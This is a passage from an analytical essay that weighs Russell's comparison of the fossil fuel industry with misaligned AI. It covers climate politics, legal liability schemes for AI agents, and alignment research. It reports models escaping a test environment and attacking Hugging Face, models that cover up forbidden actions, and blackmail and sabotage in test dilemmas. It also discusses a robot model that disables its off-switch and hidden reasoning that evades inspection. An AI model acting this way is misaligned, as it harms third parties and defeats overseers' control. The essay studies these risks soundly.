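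Mildenberger describes those conflicts in *Carbon Captured* (2020), a study of Norway, Australia and the United States. Companies that depend on fossil fuels influence parties of the right, and unions whose members work for them influence parties of the left, so carbon-intensive interests are represented in government whoever wins an election. This account fits the American record well, but it is awkward for Russell because a coal miners' union wants jobs and wages, not profit for shareholders. The union would still have had reason to oppose climate policy if the companies had been given a better objective.

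Growth in poorer countries accounts for most of the increase in emissions since Kyoto. China produced about a tenth of the world's fossil carbon dioxide in 1990 and now produces 32 percent, according to the Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026). American advertorials had little to do with China's decision to burn coal. An earlier American climate policy might have made solar panels cheap sooner, and China might then have built fewer coal plants, but nobody can measure that effect with much confidence.

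The industry's campaign drew on these other causes. Its advertisements against Kyoto appealed to a real worry about free-riding, and the economic studies it commissioned appealed to a real worry about prices. The campaign probably delayed American policy by some years, but the world's failure to cut emissions is mostly due to other causes.

### Has the industry won?

Fossil fuel use is still close to its peak. Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026) projects 38.2 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from fossil fuels and cement in 2026, 0.4 percent less than in 2025, with a range from a 1.5 percent fall to a 0.6 percent rise. Oil accounts for most of the decline, because the Iran conflict closed the Strait of Hormuz and disrupted supplies. Coal emissions are still rising slightly. Deforestation and other land-use changes bring the total to a record 43.3 billion tonnes.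 At that rate, the world will use up the remaining carbon budget for 1.5°C of warming in less than four years.

Fossil fuels' share of the world's energy has barely moved in decades, and in 2023 the International Energy Agency described it as stuck at around 80 percent. In 2025, solar generation rose by 30 percent and renewables added more to total energy supply than any other source, for the first time outside a recession, according to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy*. Oil, gas and coal also reached record highs, so renewables were mostly meeting new demand and had not yet shrunk the industry. Carbon Brief reports that solar, wind and electric vehicles now offset about two-thirds of the emissions that rising energy demand would otherwise cause.

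Forecasts suggest that the industry has a long but less secure future. *'Largest energy shock in history' is 'turbocharging' electrification* (Evans, 2026) reports that the International Energy Agency thinks emissions may have peaked in 2025 and expects renewables to become the largest energy source in the early 2040s. The agency still expects at least 2.4°C of warming this century. *IEA Sees Permanent Change in Energy Use, Mixed Prospects for Fossil Fuels* (Beer, 2026) reports that demand for fossil fuels falls only incrementally in four of the agency's five scenarios.

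Coal companies show that political success does not guarantee commercial success. They had the most to lose from a carbon price and helped to defeat it. But Peabody Energy, the largest American coal producer, went bankrupt in 2016, and US coal output is about half what it was in 2008. Coal lost much of its market to shale gas, another fossil fuel.

The industry is winning again in Washington. In 2025, Congress cut back tax credits for wind and solar power, and the Environmental Protection Agency proposed to withdraw its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger the public, on which its climate rules depend. The agency has since denied that it has the authority to regulate these gases (Drugmand, 2026, *Big Oil And Boulder, Colorado Face Off At US Supreme Court*).

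The courts are less predictable. In *Suncor v. Boulder County*, the city and county of Boulder, Colorado, sued ExxonMobil and Suncor under state law in 2018 for local damage from climate change. The case has not reached trial. The companies argue that the Constitution and the federal Clean Air Act bar such claims, and the Trump administration supports them. Boulder's lawyer told the Supreme Court on October 5, 2026, that the case was about deception, not emissions. More than two dozen similar claims may depend on the ruling, according to *Supreme Court Weighs Landmark Climate Deception Case Against Oil Companies* (Kusnetz, 2026).

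Several justices doubted the constitutional argument. Elena Kagan asked where the text and precedent for it were. Brett Kavanaugh, however, pointed to a "wall of precedents" limiting what states can do about pollution from elsewhere. The court might also decide that it should not hear the case yet, which would send Boulder back to the Colorado courts. Ford (2026) considered the outcome open in *The Supreme Court Splinters in an Important Climate Case*. The court had not ruled by early December.

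The industry's successes can undermine each other. Its lawyers say that the Clean Air Act displaces state lawsuits, which is harder to argue if the act gives the Environmental Protection Agency no power over greenhouse gases. Republicans in Congress have introduced bills that would shield fossil fuel companies from climate lawsuits whatever the court decides, a protection the companies would need less if they were sure of winning.

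### Did it take superhuman intelligence?

The industry mostly needed to keep things as they were, which in Russell's comparison with chess means it needed only a draw. The American political system makes that easy. Suppose a climate bill has to pass five stages, such as a committee, each chamber of Congress, the president and the courts, with an independent 80 percent chance at each. Its overall chance is 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent. If opponents cut the chance at one stage to 40 percent, they halve the total. To restore it, supporters would have to raise the chance at all four other stages to about 95 percent.

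The industry also had money and a narrow interest. A senator has to think about health care, wars and the next election, while an oil company's lobbyists can work on the same few laws for decades. The industry's methods were not new. Tobacco companies had paid for research and advertising that cast doubt on the dangers of smoking since the 1950s, and a 1969 memo from one of them described doubt as its "product".

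The industry has achieved much of what it wanted on American climate policy, which is enough to make it intelligent in Russell's sense. But an intelligence inferred only from the industry's success cannot explain that success. A claim that the industry outthought its opponents would need signs of unusual foresight or skill, and there are few. The Global Climate Coalition lost major members within a decade, the 1998 plan reached a newspaper within weeks, and Exxon left documents that its opponents now cite in court.

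## How far the case carries over to AI agents

Russell's fourth premise is that the failure over climate change has the same structure as the one he expects from AI. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues goals by taking actions over many steps with little supervision. It differs from an oil company in many ways, but not all of these differences weaken the inference from one to the other. Some suggest that an AI agent would be harder to stop than Exxon.

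### Speed and quality of thought

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on the dangers of AI, argues in Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* that companies outperform individuals mainly on work they can divide. No single engineer could design an airliner as good as Boeing's. But if Microsoft had tried to win at Go in 2010, it could have done little better than pick its strongest player, who would have lost to the world champion. Garry Kasparov likewise won a chess game against thousands of people who voted on their moves online. Yudkowsky thinks corporate strategy is more like Go than airliner design, and that companies often plan worse than their own chief executives.

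A simple model shows why extra people add so little. Suppose each employee proposes one plan, the quality of plans follows a normal distribution with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, and the company always picks the best. The chosen plan has an average quality of 100 with one employee, 123 with ten, 138 with a hundred and 149 with a thousand, so the last 900 people add only 11 points. Even this overstates how well the company would do, because colleagues tend to have similar ideas and somebody has to recognize the best one.

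Hiring does not make anyone think faster either. The explainer *are corporations superintelligent* points out that no number of people could write an operating system in a minute, and that ten thousand average physicists would probably have failed to invent general relativity. Software could escape these limits. Yudkowsky expects an advanced AI could run much faster than a brain, cooperate perfectly with copies of itself and improve its own algorithms. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* adds that fences and other physical barriers are less likely to contain software than people.

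The faster an AI agent acts, the less time people have to correct it. If a regulator needs a year to respond to each move, a company that also needs a year makes one move per response, while an agent that needs a week makes 52. The fossil fuel industry's campaign lasted decades, which gave its opponents time to find documents, file lawsuits and develop solar panels. On this view, Russell's example understates the danger, since the industry was slow and no cleverer than its managers but still achieved much of its objective.

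That argument works only if the industry succeeded by being clever. It succeeded largely because it had money and a narrow interest, and because the political system makes laws easy to block. An AI agent would not automatically have any of these advantages, so the case is weak evidence about how much extra intelligence is worth. It does suggest that an optimizer with enough power can be hard to stop even if it isn't especially intelligent.

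### Dependence on people

Companies consist of people, and Yudkowsky thinks this limits the harm they will do. He compares them with a paperclip maximizer, an imaginary AI that would turn everything, including humans, into paperclips. Even a tobacco company's staff would refuse to do that. Executives also have reason to be cautious, because they can go to prison for a crime that benefits the company.

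These limits work best against harm that is sudden and obvious. Climate damage is gradual and falls mostly on strangers, so an executive could approve a new oil field without feeling threatened by it. A few employees refused or leaked documents, but most could keep their jobs without risking their lives.

Companies also need workers and customers. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that people influence the economy, the state and culture partly because these systems need them. For example, a government that relies on taxpayers has a reason to keep them prosperous. As AI takes over people's roles, that reason weakens, and humanity could permanently lose control without a sudden leap in AI capability or a hostile machine. The blogger Scott Alexander imagined an extreme version in *Ascended Economy?* (2016), when people were starting to discuss automating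 corporations themselves. He compared the result to a strategy game in which players mine resources to build weapons to conquer territory with more resources, "and so on forever".

Oil states offer a partial precedent. Political scientists have long argued that governments that depend on oil revenue are less accountable to their citizens because they need less tax from them. Norway is an exception, perhaps because it was already a stable democracy when it found oil. If so, institutions that people build before they lose their economic leverage may survive its loss.

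*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of this and similar scenarios, points out that they all assume technological progress continues without interruption while people gradually lose influence. But people who are losing their jobs can still vote, and they might interrupt that progress. They may also organize more easily than the victims of climate change, because a lost job is a large, visible loss to one person.

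The history of climate policy gives some reason to doubt that depending on workers restrains a company. Coal miners' unions often opposed climate policy alongside the coal companies, so the industry's need for labor brought it political allies. A fully automated company would have no employees who could refuse an order, but it would also have none voting to protect it.

### Can laws control AI agents?

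In September 2019 Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador published an article arguing that intelligence does not create a drive to dominate. Russell and others disputed it on Facebook, in an exchange a reader preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. LeCun argued that designing objectives for powerful entities is an old problem. He said that people teach children how to behave, correct adults with laws, and even fix misaligned values in "super-human and super-intelligent entities, such as corporations and governments". He admitted that correcting corporations and governments occasionally fails, and called such failures a much more immediate existential threat than AI.

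When LeCun said that existential threats have to be explicitly designed, Russell cited climate change in reply. Nobody created the corporation to endanger humanity, he wrote, but fossil fuel companies began planning for global warming five decades ago and ran a campaign that "outwitted the rest of the human race", winning in the real world even though they lost the academic argument. Earlier in the exchange, he had credited Hillis with the example of fossil fuel companies as profit maximizers. LeCun never answered the climate example directly.

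LeCun's better argument was that machines should be easier to control than companies, because a law can change a company's incentives only from outside, whereas engineers can modify a machine's objective directly. His example was Facebook's decision to stop maximizing clicks. In the transcript, Russell says that clicks were the wrong objective and LeCun does not, so LeCun conceded less than Russell later remembered. But being able to change a machine's objective helps only if the people who can do it want to. Russell pointed out that Facebook's system sits inside a company with its own fixed objective, profit, so the public cannot switch it off.

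Russell also conceded that pollution is relatively easy to measure and tax, "unless the offender is too powerful", while the harm from manipulating people's preferences is very hard to price. This points to a difference between the two cases. Economists knew how to correct an oil company's objective but could not get governments to do it, whereas nobody yet knows how to write down a complete objective for an advanced AI. The climate case is evidence about the political problem of getting objectives corrected, but offers little on the technical problem of specifying them.

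The debate also produced a simple model of when threats work. In Russell's example, a coffee-fetching robot has a button that disables the human who might switch it off. If the chance of being switched off is *p*, the robot fetches the coffee with probability 1 − *p* when it leaves the button alone, so it presses the button for any *p* above zero. Zador objected that attacking people is risky because they retaliate. If pressing the button leads others to stop the robot with probability *r*, the robot presses it only when *r* is less than *p*. Laws work by raising *r*, which requires someone who can identify the culprit and is strong enough to carry out the threat.

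*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes a way to identify the culprit when an AI agent causes harm. This is difficult because AI agents can copy themselves, split, merge and vanish, and punishing one copy will not deter another with different goals. The paper's solution is the "A-corp", a company that humans own and AIs run. It could hold property, sign contracts and face lawsuits, and it would need a secure digital certificate for every legally valid action. Investigators could use the certificate to trace a human owner. The company's assets would give courts leverage over the AIs, because almost any goal requires money and computing power. This is a clever use of the reasoning behind Russell's coffee robot, since the need for resources that makes an optimizer dangerous also gives courts a way to deter it.

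Arbel and colleagues expect the AIs in charge of an A-corp to share control only with AIs that have the same goals. A-corps that chose badly would waste their resources and fail. The survivors would pursue coherent goals and respond to liability. But those goals might not be good, and a company pursuing them would fit Russell's description better than Exxon does. It would also have the same reason as any polluter to lobby against rules that cost it money.

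Liability also can't take more from an A-corp than it has to lose. Suppose an A-corp can gain 50 from an action that does 1,000 of damage, with a 10 percent chance that a court makes it pay. If it can pay in full, the expected penalty is 100 and it refrains. If it has only 200 to lose, the expected penalty is 20 and it goes ahead. The gap between damage and assets is widest for catastrophic harm.

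One of the larger worries is that an AI might behave well only until it is strong enough to rebel. The proposal's defenders reply that a lawful route to wealth makes rebellion less attractive, and that other A-corps with a stake in the legal order would help suppress it. They also argue that if A-corps came to own much of the economy, governments could tax them and share the proceeds, because humans would still vote. The climate case makes this last reply less reassuring. Oil companies have always had assets that courts could seize and governments could tax, but it was hard to get anyone to do either.

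The legal scholar Simon Chesterman is more skeptical of legal personality for AI. In *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026), he argues that the analogy with corporations fails because people can ultimately trace a company's decisions to human agents, while an AI's actions may be opaque even to its makers. Legal personality could also shield manufacturers from liability. If a self-driving car were a legal person, its maker could tell victims to sue the car, which might own nothing. Chesterman prefers strict duties of oversight and a requirement to set money aside for potential harm, though he does not rule out corporate structures for AI. Requiring each A-corp to carry enough insurance would meet part of his objection, but no insurer could cover the worst cases.

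### Objectives that nobody wrote down

A polluting firm's profit formula visibly omits the damage the firm causes, but today's language models have no such formula. Developers train a model to predict text, then reward it for following instructions and ethical guidelines and for solving problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code. A user's request and the developer's standing instructions add further aims. Arbel and colleagues describe the resulting goals as generalizations from all these sources, which no human fully controls or observes.

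Russell's standard model still describes how AI agents are trained, since developers choose a reward and optimize for it, but it may not describe the trained system. LeCun made this point in the *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, saying that AI systems optimize an objective in training and afterwards carry out tasks without regard to it. Unlike King Midas, who got exactly what he specified, developers may get a language model that has learned something they never specified, and writing a better objective might not be enough to prevent that.

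The best evidence comes from experiments on Claude, a family of models made by the AI company Anthropic. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested models on fictional dilemmas in which they could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations reduced its rate of misbehavior only from 22 to 15 percent. When the examples also explained the ethical reasons for resisting, the rate fell to about 3 percent, and a larger set of these examples reduced it to about 1 percent.

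A very different set of training examples, in which a user faced the dilemma and the AI gave advice, worked just as well with one twenty-eighth of the text. The resulting model also did better on a broader test of behavior. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained directly on dilemmas like those in the test, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

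Kutasov and colleagues think the blackmail came mainly from a gap in training. Earlier safety training consisted almost entirely of conversations, so a model acting on its own fell back on what it had learned from ordinary text, probably including science fiction about dangerous AIs. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models with identical final training can adopt different values if they were earlier trained on different documents about how they should behave, so inspecting the final reward would not reveal the cause of the difference.

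Researchers disagree about how far good training generalizes. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents devise fixes for ten known problems, including deception and flattery. The best fixes beat the methods of 28 experienced human researchers. They also worked on a test the agents had not trained against and on models up to 4.7 times larger. But Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". He reports that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take.

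Both findings can be right, since Chen and colleagues chose failures that researchers already knew how to measure. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger (2025) judges most current language models to be pretty well aligned but is still very worried about future ones. Most of this research comes from Anthropic and concerns its own products. That is a reason to treat it cautiously but not to dismiss it, since Exxon's own scientists were right about the climate.

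AI models are easier to study than oil companies in one respect: researchers can train the same model in several ways and compare the results, which they could never do with Exxon. They can also read a model's written reasoning, much as historians read Exxon's memos, but that record is becoming less complete. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, which is why his team is working on ways to inspect a model's internal activity.

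Training may also be pushing models toward the kind of system Russell describes. Arbel and colleagues suggest that rewarding a model for solving long problems makes it both able and inclined to pursue goals. An agent that persistently pursues whatever task it is given has no single permanent objective, but it could still resist correction until it finishes the task.

### The companies that build AI

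Ted Chiang drew the opposite lesson from the resemblance between companies and AI. He thought technology executives were imagining a machine that behaved like their own companies, and that the companies were the real danger. *Corporations are robots, my friend* (2017) quotes his essay of that December, in which he called Silicon Valley's idea of superintelligence "no-holds-barred capitalism".

Alexander replied in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018) that such a resemblance cannot show that AI is safe. Fusion power plants would resemble stars, he pointed out, but nobody concludes that they are impossible. He added that the worry began with Yudkowsky and the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, before Silicon Valley took it up. Some of his readers thought he had missed the point, because Chiang was using AI to attack capitalism. Alexander's logic is right, but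 it also applies to Russell's comparison. A resemblance to oil companies is evidence that AI is dangerous only if the same mechanism operates in both.

*Good News and Bad News About AGI and Climate Change* (Hattiangadi, Dubhashi and colleagues, 2026) gives a more recent version of Chiang's view. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's models broke out of their test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Many people said that the models had gone rogue. The paper puts full responsibility on OpenAI, which had trained the models to be highly persistent, removed many safeguards and left them running for weeks with too little supervision.

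The critics are right that OpenAI was responsible, but that makes the models' behavior no less worrying. By the critics' own account, the models faced seemingly impossible tasks and kept going until they exploited weaknesses in real software. That looks a lot like the failure Russell describes, in which a system pursues its task at the expense of something the task left out. The critics also call the expectation of human-level AI baseless because nobody has a precise plan for building it. But engineers have often built things before they understood them, and the July incident did not require human-level AI.

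Their other complaint is about AI's energy use, which they expect to reach 3 percent of global consumption by 2030, with fossil fuels meeting most of the extra demand. An AI company whose models do exactly what it wants still adds to the damage missing from the oil company's accounts when it buys power from gas plants.

The futurist Alex Steffen sees strong parallels between the AI and climate crises, but also a difference. *Is AI digital coal?* (2026) says that some people in the AI industry have a commercial interest in describing the worst cases, because this makes their products seem more powerful. Exxon did not promote its oil in 1972 by saying it would melt the ice caps. AI companies have therefore given the public more warning than oil companies did, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for the industry to slow down. But warnings are easy to give, and a company's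 position can change, as BP's did when it stopped supporting cap-and-trade.

Chiang's view mostly extends Russell's. Russell said in 2019 that Facebook's algorithm was one fixed-objective system inside another, and he has recently criticized AI companies in the same way. If both an AI and the company that owns it can be misaligned, fixing one is not enough. An AI that perfectly served a polluting company would make it better at polluting, and a well-regulated company could still build an AI it did not understand.

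The two views do conflict over what would happen if a company sincerely put safety ahead of profit. If the companies were the whole problem, that would solve it. The Claude experiments suggest otherwise, because blackmail did not help Anthropic's profits and its researchers still needed several attempts to train the behavior out. Competition may explain why Anthropic released models before it had found the gap in their training, but it does not explain why a model trained on a lot of fiction tried blackmail when someone threatened to switch it off.
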